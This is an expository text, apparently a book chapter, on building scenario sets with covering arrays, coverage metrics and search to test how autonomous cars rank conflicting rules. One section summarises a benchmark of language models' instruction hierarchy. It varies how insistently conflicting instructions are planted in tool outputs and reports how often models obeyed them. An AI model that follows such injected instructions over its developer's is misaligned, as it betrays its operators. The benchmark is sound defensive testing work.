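Such a search assumes that the agent, or the person judging it, changes its choice only once. There is evidence against this for driving software. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports simulation tests of eight open autopilots, four of them modular programs and four based on end-to-end neural networks. In each test, the car had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction while a vehicle with right of way approached. It could wait, or go first if the other vehicle was far enough away.

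The researchers used the car's own braking and acceleration to calculate where that switch should occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car needs five seconds to reach the meeting point if it accelerates, and the other vehicle travels at the speed limit of 15 metres per second. The car can safely go first only if the other vehicle is at least 75 metres away and there is room to stop behind any vehicle ahead. If the car would take seven seconds at its current speed, a test with the other vehicle more than 105 metres away is uninformative, because the car gets through without reacting. The useful levels are just below 75 metres and between 75 and 105 metres.

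Failures clustered at the switch. All eight autopilots failed there in some cases, and seven did so in two or more of the four types of scenario. At junctions with yield signs, those seven failed at the switch in 47.5 to 71.5 percent of test cases. Five autopilots, including the four neural ones, also failed some easier cases after passing harder ones. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3 percent of cases in the types of scenario where it occurred. Passing at a severe level therefore doesn't guarantee passing at a mild one, so a set also needs a few levels well away from the switch.

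These tests concern the point where going first becomes safe, which software can calculate from speeds and distances, whereas the flip in the van example comes from a designer's preference. The results therefore apply to the van example only by analogy, but software that misplaces a flip it could calculate may well misplace one it has to learn from examples.

Severity also has an upper limit. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that attributed 151 of 192 simulated accidents to the other vehicles. The test generator, AV-Fuzzer, had made the situations harder until the car had little chance of avoiding an accident. In a rule conflict the agent has to violate some rule, so the limit is the point where it can no longer choose which one. If a child steps out two metres in front of a fast car, the car will hit the child whatever it does. That scenario can test braking, but not how the car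 ranks P against S.

### Writing down the context

The usual starting point for context is the car's operational design domain (ODD). The international standard for writing one down is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023). It grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). The British Standards Institution (BSI) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the international standard, adding attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users (BSI, *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2025).

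Both standards arrange conditions as a tree with three main branches:

- **Scenery** is everything that does not move from its place, including traffic lights. It covers zones such as school zones, the drivable area, junctions, special structures and temporary ones. The drivable area alone has six attributes, among them its geometry, lanes, signs and surface.
- **Environmental conditions** include weather, particles in the air, light and, in the ISO version, the car's data connection.
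- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the car itself.

An ODD consists of statements that include, exclude or set conditions on these attributes. For the example car, an invented ODD might include minor roads, rain, darkness, pedestrians and cyclists, and exclude motorways and snow. It might also allow 45 km/h on dry roads but 30 km/h in rain. Khastgir's example also links speed to weather, with a maximum of 70 miles per hour when dry and 40 in rain. Boundaries have to be objective, so "heavy rain" needs a figure, for example in millimetres per hour.

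The attributes in PAS 1883 can serve as context factors and their subdivisions as levels. For example, the standard names seven types of drivable area, from motorways to parking and shared space, which would make one factor with seven levels. It also requires a developer who names only a broad attribute to comply with everything beneath it in the tree, which prevents a short description from hiding a large domain. A car approved for "junctions" without further detail must handle roundabouts as well as crossroads, so a coverage count should include both.

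The ODD may also leave out conditions that the car will meet. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the car will be deployed. If the ODD excludes snow but the town has snowy winters, the car needs a safe way to stop driving when snow begins. Stopping can create conflicts, for instance if the only place to pull over is a cycle lane. A list restricted to conditions inside the ODD would miss these conflicts.

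### How testers measure coverage of an ODD

The standards define the conditions but not how to test them. ISO states that its document does not cover test procedures for the attributes. One way to measure coverage is to divide the domain into classes and count how many appear. *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022) describes a tool that does this with formulas for conditions such as "a pedestrian crossed within ten metres of the car". The tool assigns each stretch of driving to a class according to which formulas hold.

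The data came from 100 simulated runs of five minutes each, with 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The researchers treated each vehicle in turn as the car under test, which gave them 113,767 stretches of driving.

| What the classes distinguish | Classes seen | Classes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Road network | 11 | 11 |
| Weather, traffic density and time of day | 41 | 42 |
| Pedestrians | 76 | 84 |
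| Manoeuvres and other road users | 70 | 96 |
| Roads, manoeuvres and other road users | 175 | 360 |
| Everything together | 1,338 | 5,040 |

Just over a quarter of the full combinations appeared, though some of the missing ones may be impossible. A report that gave only the first two rows would make the set look nearly complete. A list of 3,702 missing classes is of little use, so the tool also reports pairs of features that never occurred together.

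Random driving fills gaps in coverage slowly when a feature is rare. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) point out that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts in total. Choosing each new scenario for the coverage it adds is quicker, and their open-source testing tool, *ComOpT*, does this. It measures k-way coverage, another name for t-way coverage, over categories such as weather, road and manoeuvre.

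The paper's simplified example has three kinds of weather, two kinds of road (straight or a T-junction) and three manoeuvres (drive straight, turn left or make a U-turn). ComOpT makes a table for each pair of categories, with a cell for each combination of levels. The tables have six cells for weather and road, nine for weather and manoeuvre, and five for road and manoeuvre, because a car cannot turn left on a straight road. A scenario fills one cell in each table. After "sunny, straight road, drive straight", an optimisation program finds a possible scenario that fills the most empty cells, in this case "rainy, T-junction, U-turn", which fills three more. Covering all 20 cells takes at least nine scenarios, since each fills only one of the nine cells for weather and manoeuvre.

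The researchers used ComOpT to test version 6.0 of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, on a simulated map of part of San Francisco. They took the first 15 combinations ComOpT proposed for two-way coverage and turned each into three runnable scenarios with exact positions and speeds. When a scenario revealed no problem, ComOpT added a vehicle and adjusted its starting point until the vehicle reached a chosen spot just before Apollo did.

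| | Scenarios | With any problem | With a collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen for coverage** | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| **With added vehicles** | 273 | 243 | 130 |

Apollo sometimes failed to make a simple right turn because it had not changed lanes first. It also followed other vehicles too closely, sped up and slowed down for no visible reason, and ran red lights when it had room to stop. The share of scenarios with some problem was nearly the same in both groups, at 87 and 89 percent, but the share with a collision or near miss rose from 11 to 48 percent when vehicles arrived at awkward moments. Covering pairs of conditions was enough to find clumsy driving, but most of the dangerous cases depended on timing within a combination the set already covered.

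Like ComOpT, the newer *WM-Cov* counts pairs of features. Li, Sifakis and colleagues instead divide coverage into a static part, the road layout and traffic pattern, and a dynamic part, how everyone moves. For the dynamic part, they focus on the hardest cases that the car can still handle safely. But they argue that this saves work only if an autopilot that passes a hard case also passes the easier ones. Most of the eight autopilots did not do so reliably.

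### What ODD coverage misses

A set of scenarios can fully cover an ODD without containing any rule conflict, just as it can fully cover rain, darkness and traffic without containing one. Schallau and Naujokat's classes record weather, junctions, pedestrians and oncoming traffic, but they have no feature for a blocked lane or a deadline, so scenarios for all 5,040 classes could still leave out S–G. The ComOpT experiment had a similar gap. The roads on its map did not permit overtaking in the oncoming lane, and Apollo did not do so, so even full coverage of the map could not show when Apollo would pull out around a van.

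The omission follows from what an ODD is for. ISO distinguishes an ODD, which gives the conditions, from a scenario, which adds what the road users do. Whether two rules conflict depends on those actions and on goals. A passenger's deadline is not scenery, weather or traffic, so G does not appear in the ODD.

Context coverage therefore has to be counted within each conflict. Suppose a developer chooses three context factors with two levels each: the oncoming lane is empty or busy, the road is dry or wet, and it is day or night. Pairing each of the 12 conflicts with each of the six levels gives at most 72 cells to fill. Some are impossible, since C–G on a one-way street has no oncoming lane. If the set contains S–G only on dry days with an empty lane, it fills three of the six cells for that conflict, even if other scenarios supply plenty of rain and darkness. (Covering arrays can keep the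 number of scenarios down when severity levels join the table.)

The factors to include depend on the conflict. Some change what the agent can do. For example, a wet road lengthens the stopping distance, so a child the car could have avoided on a dry day now creates a conflict between P and S. Other factors, like the oncoming traffic, change which choice is right.

It also helps to include a few factors that should not change the system's behaviour. In one test by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, the autopilot LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When they added another vehicle ten metres behind that one, LMDrive stopped and let both pass, although the extra vehicle did not affect whether it could safely go first.

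Varying such details can also inflate a count. The same researchers cite an analysis of 330 scenarios from DoppelTest, another test generator, in which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of these were distinct, and the other 48 differed from them in objects irrelevant to the car's decision. Variants like these can test whether an agent is consistent, but they should not count as coverage of new conflicts.

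### Source, strength and presentation in tests of language models

Language models have a similar fixed ranking, called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions, in the system prompt, outrank the user's, which outrank any instructions in material returned by a tool, such as an email or a web page. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, built a test set around conflicts in this hierarchy.

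Their set varies five factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Source of the conflicting instruction | the user, or the output of a tool |
| Requirement at stake | seven categories, such as format, disclosure and permission to use a tool, divided into 48 families |
| Strength of the guidance | three |
| Phrasing of the user's request | two |
| Manner of presentation in the tool output | four, from plain to insistent (tool conflicts only) |

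In conflicts with the user, strength is how firmly the system prompt words the rule. In conflicts with a tool output, it is how strongly the system prompt warns the model not to trust such outputs.

The benchmark has 2,688 scenarios, of which 499 are conflicts with the user and 1,824 are conflicts with a tool output. The tool-output conflicts vary by three levels of strength, two phrasings and four presentations, which make 24 combinations. Since 1,824 is 76 times 24, the benchmark appears to include each basic case in every combination. The user conflicts don't cover every combination, because the strongest wording assumes an open challenge to the rule and doesn't suit an indirect request.

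The other 365 scenarios contain no conflict, which corresponds to a severity of zero. A model that does well on the conflicts only by refusing everything would fail these controls. Models succeeded on 96.6 percent of them when the source was the user and 98.3 percent when it was a tool, so their failures on the conflicts are unlikely to come from a general inability to do the tasks.

McCauley and colleagues ran 32 model configurations through the set five times each. Overall compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. Compliance averaged 84.6 percent when the conflict came from the user and 69.6 percent when it came from a tool. The two scores had a correlation of 0.83 across models, but there were large exceptions. One configuration of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 percent on user conflicts and 61.2 percent on tool conflicts, so testing it with only one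 source would have given a misleading result.

Stronger guidance raised average compliance in tool conflicts from 63.4 to 69.3 and then 76.2 percent. More insistent presentation lowered it from 75.4 percent for the plainest version to 64.0 percent for the most insistent. The gap between the plainest and most insistent versions was 14.8 percentage points with the weakest guidance and 7.9 with the strongest. The researchers could see this interaction only because they crossed the two factors instead of varying one at a time.

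The averages hide opposite reactions among models. Grok 4.20 complied more often with the most insistent presentation (77.2 percent) than with the plainest (50.6 percent). In tool conflicts, Grok and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored almost the same with the weakest guidance (31.0 and 31.6 percent), but with the strongest guidance Grok rose to 88.9 percent and Nova only to 35.2 percent. A developer therefore cannot assume that a level that is hard for one model will be hard for another.

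When a level changes more than one thing, its results are harder to interpret. In conflicts with the user, average compliance rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent at the middle strength, then fell to 85.0 percent at the highest. But the highest strength also prescribed a particular form of refusal, and a model that kept the original rule without giving that refusal failed, so the drop does not show that firmer wording made models break the rule more often.

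None of these factors is severity in the sense of the two numbers. Strength describes how firm the guidance is, and even a firmly worded ban may cover only a harmless word. McCauley and colleagues say that their categories do not reflect how often incidents happen in deployment or how serious they are. The scoring is also pass or fail, although the language models that judged some of the answers used a four-step scale. In tests of forbidden topics, those judges rated 5.4 percent of answers as partly fulfilling the forbidden request and 3.7 percent as fulfilling it completely, but both count equally as failures. To add severity, a developer could keep the source and wording fixed and vary what is at stake on each side. For example, a disclosure rule could protect either a shop's opening hours or a patient's diagnosis, while the user's reason for asking could range from curiosity to an emergency.

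## Building the scenario set with covering arrays

Severity and context levels multiply the possible scenarios until there are too many to build. A covering array of strength *t* reduces the number by covering every combination of levels for any *t* factors, rather than for all factors at once. The developer can treat either each rule or the conflict itself as a factor.

### Each rule as an on/off factor

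In this design a rule is either active or inactive in a scenario. For on/off factors at strength 2, there is an exact formula for the minimum. *N* scenarios are enough for up to

(*N* − 1 choose ⌈*N*/2⌉)

factors, where "*a* choose *b*" is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*, and the brackets mean rounding up. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) credits the result to Katona and to Kleitman and Spencer, who published it separately in 1973.

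| Number of scenarios | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rules they can serve | 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 35 |

The car's six rules therefore need six scenarios, and the driving benchmark's 19 rules need eight. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), a module of the mathematics software SageMath, builds such arrays, including one with eight rows for 20 factors.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes the construction. No rule is active in the first scenario. Each rule is active in a different set of three of the other five scenarios. Any two of these sets overlap, so every two rules are active together in at least one scenario. Each set also contains a scenario that the other lacks, so each rule is active at least once without the other.

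A cyclist close enough to activate the car's rule C also activates rule P, so C is never active without P. In the array below, C is therefore active in two of the three scenarios where P is active.

| Scenario | P | V | S | L | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on | on | off |
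| 5 | off | off | on | on | off | on |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | on | on |

Each of the 15 pairs of rules is active together in at least one scenario, but no pair has to conflict. An ordinary drive to the station would satisfy scenario 5, for example. The array also can't include the parked van, because S and G are active together only in scenarios 5 and 6, where V is off, and a van in the lane turns V on.

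Higher strength helps only partly. According to Lawrence and colleagues' figures, six on/off factors need 12 scenarios at strength 3 and 21 at strength 4. A strength-3 array must include a scenario with V, S and G all active, which could include the van, but the van could just as well be parked at the kerb. Larger rule sets also put more active rules in each scenario. For 19 rules in eight scenarios, the construction activates an average of about 11 rules per scenario after the first, and the outcome may not show which rule gave way to which.

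The design is easy to extend. If the designer adds a seventh rule, the six existing scenarios can stay as they are, with the new rule inactive. Two more scenarios have the new rule active, one with all the other rules active and one with none of them. This makes eight scenarios, two more than the minimum for seven rules. Lawrence and colleagues generalize this step to any strength.

The on/off design works best where activating a rule is as simple as changing a setting. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (Stöckle, Sammereier and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a Windows 10 security guide with 507 rules. Administrators hesitate to follow such guides because a secure setting may stop other software from working. Sometimes several rules break a function only in combination. This resembles a minimal conflict, because the administrator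 cannot keep both the function and all the rules.

The researchers generated arrays with one column per rule, applied each combination of rules to a virtual machine and checked whether the software still worked. They then trained a decision tree, a kind of flowchart learned from data, to find the rules responsible for failures. In one trial, a script that created a user account with a six-character password stopped working when all the rules were applied. After 305 combinations and about 12 hours, the tree correctly identified the rule responsible, which required passwords of at least 14 characters.

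In 201 simulated cases where the rules responsible for the failure were known, the method identified them 77 percent of the time. Arrays of strength 2 and 3 did worse than the researchers expected, mainly because they gave the tree too little data. A strength-2 array for the 507 rules has only 20 rows, which is enough to include every pair of rules but often not enough to work out which pair caused a failure.

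### The conflict as a factor

The alternative is to name the conflict in each row and use the other factors for its severity and context. The levels below are invented.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Conflict | the 11 pairs |
| Severity of the first rule | mild, moderate, severe |
| Severity of the second rule | mild, moderate, severe |
| Road | single lane, two-way, two lanes in one direction |
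| Visibility | clear, rain, dark |
| Other traffic | light, heavy |

These factors have 11 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,782 combinations. A strength-2 array needs at least 33 rows, because the 11 pairs and the three levels of any one severity form 33 combinations, and each row contains only one of them.

Such a lower bound isn't always attainable. For factors with more than two levels, mathematicians know the exact minimum in few cases. Kokkala, Meagher and Naserasr (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, put the count at 21 beyond those where the simple bound is exact. In this example, 33 rows are enough. Each pair gets three scenarios, and each three-level factor takes all its levels once within those three. The developer then lines the levels up differently from one pair to the next, so that the full set also covers the combinations of severity, road, visibility and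 traffic. Six of the rows might be:

| Conflict | First severity | Second severity | Road | Visibility | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L–G | mild | mild | single lane | clear | light |
| L–G | moderate | moderate | two-way | rain | heavy |
| L–G | severe | severe | two lanes | dark | light |
| C–G | mild | moderate | two lanes | clear | heavy |
| C–G | moderate | severe | single lane | rain | light |
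| C–G | severe | mild | two-way | dark | heavy |

Two of the C–G rows are impossible because C–G needs a road with no second lane. If the developer deletes them, the set loses seven possible combinations, such as C–G in the dark and C–G in heavy traffic. A better fix is to change the road to a single lane in both rows and let other pairs supply the missing combinations of road and severity, which keeps the set at 33 rows.

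Other pairs also need constraints. P–S, V–S and S–G require a two-way road. On a two-way road, P–V requires heavy traffic, because the conflict would be P–V–S if the oncoming lane were clear. An array with 33 rows can satisfy these constraints as well.

A more serious weakness of strength 2 is that the conflict takes up one of the two factors, so the array tests each pair against only one other factor at a time. Each pair has nine combinations of severities, and the array includes only three of them. Suppose a car correctly waits behind the van when the delay is short, but after a long delay it pulls out even into heavy traffic. Only a scenario that combines S–G, a long delay and heavy traffic can expose this fault, and a strength-2 array may not contain one.

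Strength 3 closes this gap, but needs at least 11 × 3 × 3 = 99 scenarios. Without the constraints, the true minimum is 110. Nine scenarios per pair are just enough to combine the four three-level factors, but they can't also combine every level of those factors with both light and heavy traffic. Adding a tenth scenario per pair makes this possible.

A developer can also use mixed strength, setting a higher strength for some factors than for others. The conflict, the two severities and traffic matter most to the right choice here, so the developer might require every combination of values for the conflict and any two of the other three. Road and visibility would need only strength 2. The 99 scenarios would then cover all nine combinations of severities for each pair, with each severity level appearing in both light and heavy traffic.

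### How an algorithm builds the array

The 33-row array was simple enough to design by hand. For larger tables, developers use programs such as ACTS, a tool from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its IPOG algorithm adds one factor at a time:

1. Write out every combination of levels of the first *t* factors, one per row.
2. Add the next factor as a new column. Go down the rows, giving each the level that covers the most combinations still missing.
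3. If combinations are still missing, add rows for them and leave any unneeded entries open.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining factor.

At strength 2, starting with rain and darkness gives four rows. Adding oncoming traffic produces the four-row table used earlier to introduce covering arrays. Adding a fourth factor, whether the road is in a school zone, gives the following result:

| Scenario | Rain | Dark | Oncoming traffic | School zone |
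|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | any | any | yes | no |
| 6 | any | any | no | yes |

The formula for on/off factors gives a minimum of five scenarios, so the algorithm has used one too many. The mistake is in scenario 4, where it chose "no" because that covered two missing combinations and "yes" covered only one. If it had chosen "yes", a single extra row (rain, dark and traffic, but no school zone) would have completed the array. IPOG is greedy: it takes the best immediate option and never revises it. The same weakness helps explain why Stöckle and colleagues got 20 rows for 507 rules when the formula's minimum is 13.

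When there are constraints, the algorithm removes impossible combinations from the list it has to cover and rejects any level that would make a row impossible. For a C–G row, it can only choose a single-lane road. It also has to check that every partial row can be completed. For example, if the car's ODD excludes single-lane roads, a row that starts with C–G has no possible road. For mixed strength, the developer adds the required three-way combinations to the list.

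The resources needed can grow quickly as strength increases. The table shows Stöckle and colleagues' results for their 507 rules, using IPOG and a faster variant, IPOG-D, on a server with 40 processor cores.

| Strength | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows with IPOG | 20 | 70 | 209 | not completed |
| Rows with IPOG-D | 20 | 78 | 305 | 5,545 |
| Time with IPOG | 0.7 seconds | 6 minutes | 2 days | not completed |
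| Time with IPOG-D | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13.7 days |

A table with six factors takes far less computing. For driving scenarios, turning each row into a working scene with the right severities takes more work than computing the table.

### Triples and the order of events

To add C–S–G to the set, the developer gives the conflict factor a twelfth level. A conflict of three rules has three severities, so the table also needs a third severity column, with the entry "none" in every row for a pair. Only the C–S–G rows can have a mild, moderate or severe entry in that column, so they alone must cover all nine combinations of the first and third severities. This raises the total at strength 2 from 33 to 42. A developer who tests only one level of the third severity needs three extra scenarios instead of nine.

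A row also doesn't specify when things happen. If an oncoming vehicle appears before the car pulls out around the van, the car can wait. If it appears when the car is halfway past, finishing the manoeuvre may be safer than reversing. Both cases could have the same levels in the table.

Sequence coverage deals with such differences. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues, 2022) starts from a criterion by Kuhn and Higdon, which requires every ordered sequence of *t* events to occur in at least one test, possibly with other events in between. If each event happens once per test, two tests are enough to cover every ordered pair, because the second can run the events in reverse order.

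The criterion doesn't suit every kind of fault. Elyasaf and colleagues planted four faults in a program that sends messages over an unreliable connection. Each fault occurred after a particular sequence of events, such as two acknowledgements in a row. They compared random sets of ten tests with sets optimized for Kuhn and Higdon's criterion and sets optimized for events that directly follow each other. The sets for Kuhn and Higdon's criterion did worse than random sets on three of the four faults. The sets for consecutive events did best on all four, catching the rarest fault 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for random sets.

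A fault in Moodle, an online learning platform, gave the opposite result. It involved a teacher adding a question, a student submitting the exam, and the teacher then submitting the question. Tests chosen for Kuhn and Higdon's criterion caught it 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent for tests of consecutive events and 37.2 percent for random tests. The van example is closer to the Moodle case, since many other things can happen after the van parks and before an oncoming vehicle appears.

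### Whether a few factors cause most failures

The case for low strength rests on experience with conventional software. Stöckle and colleagues cite a study by Kuhn and colleagues that found no failure requiring more than six parameters. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed over 90 percent of software failures. I found no comparable count for learned agents. Even for security settings, Stöckle and colleagues had to assume that the limit of six applies.

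It may not, because a conventional program often fails when a few conditions send it down a faulty branch, whereas a neural network combines many inputs at once and may fail when several small influences add up. Suppose a network overlooks a pedestrian whenever at least five of six minor handicaps are present, such as rain, glare and dark clothing. In some six-row strength-2 arrays, including the one for the car's rules, no row has more than four factors on, so they would miss this failure. If each handicap is present half the time, six random scenarios would have about a 50 percent chance of catching it.

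Covering arrays have an advantage over random selection when a failure depends on a specific combination. The array includes all 33 combinations of a pair and its first severity in 33 scenarios. Choosing the pair and severity at random would cover an average of 64 percent of those combinations in 33 scenarios, and covering all of them would take about 135 scenarios on average.

Some important failures depend on values that an array doesn't contain. In the ComOpT tests, most of Apollo's collisions and near misses depended on arrival times. Raising the strength of the array would not have found those times, because exact timing was not one of its factors.

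Rule conflicts need a covering array of at least strength 2. It makes sense to use strength 3 for the factors that determine the right choice, however the agent is built, because the designer's preference in the van example depends on the pair, the delay and the traffic together. Additional random scenarios may catch failures that depend on more factors. Tuncali and colleagues likewise describe covering arrays as a supplement to methods such as random testing.

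### Arrays combined with search

Sim-ATAV, Tuncali and colleagues' testing framework, uses a covering array for discrete factors and a search for continuous ones. In their experiment, a simulated car drives down a one-way street with parked cars on both sides. A pedestrian steps out between two parked cars, crosses in front of the moving car, then turns back. The car detects objects with a neural network that processes images from a single camera.

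Thirteen factors are discrete, including fog, the models and colours of five vehicles and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes. Three are continuous: the starting position of the car, the position of another vehicle and the pedestrian's speed. For the array, the researchers divided each continuous factor into four levels. This gave more than 31 billion possible combinations of all the factors, but an array of 47 rows covered all 2,562 two-way combinations.

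Making the car crash was fairly easy, so the researchers looked for something harder to find. They wanted cases on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the car just avoids a collision or hits something at very low speed. The method has three steps:

1. Simulate all 47 rows and rank them by how close they come to this boundary.
2. Keep the discrete levels of the best row and vary the three continuous values in up to 50 more simulations.
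3. Move to the next-best row and repeat until the total reaches 200 simulations.

For the second step, they tried both random values and simulated annealing, a search that makes small changes and occasionally accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. They compared both versions with 200 simulations in which all 16 factors were random. Over 20 trials per method, the array followed by annealing came closest to the boundary on average. The array followed by random values came second, and fully random sampling did worst.

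The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the array, because the two array-based methods also concentrated their remaining 153 simulations on a few promising rows, while the random method spread all 200 across the whole space. Starting the same search from 47 random rows would have separated the effect of the array from that of the search.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) later extended the framework with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and requirements for individual sensors. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (Tuncali, 2019) describes how to use the rows of an array directly as starting points for the search.

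A developer could divide the work the same way for rule conflicts. The array would set the rule pair, road and visibility, and the search would vary the delay, the width of the van and the gaps in traffic. Sim-ATAV searches for the point where the car begins to violate a requirement. In a rule conflict the car always violates one of the rules, so the search should instead look for the point where the car switches from violating one rule to violating the other.

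Rule priorities can also guide a search. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) adds rulebooks to VerifAI, a toolkit that looks for scenarios in which a system violates its specification. The toolkit divides the range of each scenario parameter into intervals. After each simulation, it uses the rulebook to check whether the violations are among the worst so far, comparing higher-ranked rules first. It then samples more often from intervals that have led to such violations, while still trying those it has rarely used.

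In the test, a car and five other vehicles approached a four-way junction. Five rules each required the car to stay at least five metres from one of the vehicles. The table shows the largest number of rules the car violated in any single scenario the search found.

| | One simulation at a time | Five simulations in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules ranked** | 4 | 5 |
| **Rules unranked** | 3 | 4 |

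The researchers also tried a single objective that counted only scenarios violating all five rules, and found none. They used a different search method for that test, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

These results are of little use for studying rule conflicts. All five rules are of the same type, and a car that comes too close to five vehicles may simply have driven badly. The search is also designed to find the worst violations, so it may find one serious conflict many times and never find a milder one, though a coverage criterion requires both.

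*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) has a goal closer to coverage. It expresses Chinese traffic laws as logical formulas and derives the different ways to break each one. For example, a law of the form "whenever A or B holds, do C" can be broken by failing to do C when A holds or when B holds. At a yellow light, a car can break the law by stopping when it has already reached the line, which is inefficient, or by driving on when it has room to stop, which is dangerous.

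LawBreaker keeps a list of the violations it has not yet produced. After each batch of simulations, it selects the scenarios that came closest to producing one and creates new scenarios by altering and recombining them. The researchers derived 82 possible violations and tested two versions of Apollo in three traffic situations. With 420 scenarios per run, LawBreaker produced an average of 23 of the 82 violations, compared with 20 for randomly generated scenarios. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws tested, and 173 of the scenarios ended in accidents.

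The small advantage over random generation may be partly due to the situations chosen. A car that never leaves a junction with traffic lights cannot break most overtaking laws, however good the search is. The developer therefore also has to vary the type of situation, which a covering array can do systematically.

LawBreaker's list contains ways to break individual laws, but the same approach could work with a list of conflicts. The program would steer each new scenario towards a conflict it had not yet produced by looking for situations in which both severity numbers are above zero. Those numbers are harder to calculate than the violations LawBreaker measures. A program can measure how far the car drove over the line from the car's path alone, but to calculate how far the car had to cross, it must also find the best path the car could have taken.

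## Making each scenario reveal a priority

A scenario can contain the intended conflict without showing how an agent ranks the rules. In scenario 6 of the on/off array, P, S, C and G are all active. If the car arrives late, it may have waited for a pedestrian, stayed out of the oncoming lane at roadworks or kept its distance from a cyclist. The scenario counts towards P–G, S–G and C–G, but a tester who sees only the late arrival cannot tell which of the three rules the car put above G.

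The shortage of information becomes severe with more rules. Nineteen rules have 19! possible strict orders, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. A series of *n* two-way choices can distinguish at most 2ⁿ orders. Because 19! is between 2⁵⁶ and 2⁵⁷, identifying one order takes at least 57 such choices. Eight scenarios can make every pair of the 19 rules active together, but eight two-way choices can distinguish at most 256 orders.

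Giving the car more options in each scenario helps, but not enough. The first of the eight scenarios has no active rules, and the other seven have about 11 each. Even if the car could choose to break any one active rule in each of those seven, and the tester could always see which, there would be fewer than 20 million possible sets of results.

### Three checks on a scenario

Before counting a scenario as evidence about two rules, a developer should check three things:

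1. The two rules conflict, so both severity numbers are above zero.
2. No other rule decides the case. The two options should do equally well on every rule except the two in question.
3. Each option is open to the agent. If the car's software searches for paths only within its own lane, the car will wait behind the van whatever its ranking.

The second check fails most easily. Suppose a cyclist is riding in the oncoming lane, so that pulling out around the van breaks both S and C. If the car waits, either S or C could be the reason. If it pulls out, the result is more useful, because a car that ranks its rules strictly would do so only if G outranked both S and C.

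Very small differences can also decide a case. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rules in strict order. An outcome with violations of 3.005 and 100 beats one with 3.006 and 2, because the higher-ranked rule is compared first and any difference there settles the result. If waiting behind the van leaves the car a millimetre closer to a cyclist than pulling out does, a strict ranking with C at the top decides the case on that millimetre. The paper deals with this by grouping violations into steps, so that differences within a step don't count.

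For the third check, the developer can run a control scenario in which the same manoeuvre breaks no rule, such as one where the van blocks one of two lanes that run in the same direction. A car that fails to go round the van there lacks the ability to do so, and its waiting on the two-way road is therefore weak evidence that it ranks S above G.

### Confirming the checks with a planner

A minimum-violation planner finds the best available behaviour when an agent cannot satisfy every rule. Halder and colleagues built one for cars and illustrate it with a broken-down vehicle in the lane. They rank avoiding collisions first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. The table gives the penalties they assign to five paths, where 0 means full compliance.

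| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, with slightly more progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

Passing and returning has the lowest score, so it is the best path. If lane keeping outranked progress instead, staying in the lane would be best. The paper doesn't state this reversal, but it follows from the paper's costs. These two paths have the same collision cost and differ only on progress and lane keeping, so a car's choice between them shows how it ranks those two rules.

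A developer could check any scenario for S and G in the same way:

1. Ask the planner for a path that breaks no rule. If it finds one, there is no conflict.
2. Run the planner twice, once with S above G and once with G above S. If both runs give the same path, the scenario cannot distinguish the two rankings.
3. Compare the two paths on every other active rule. If they differ, change the scenario and start again.

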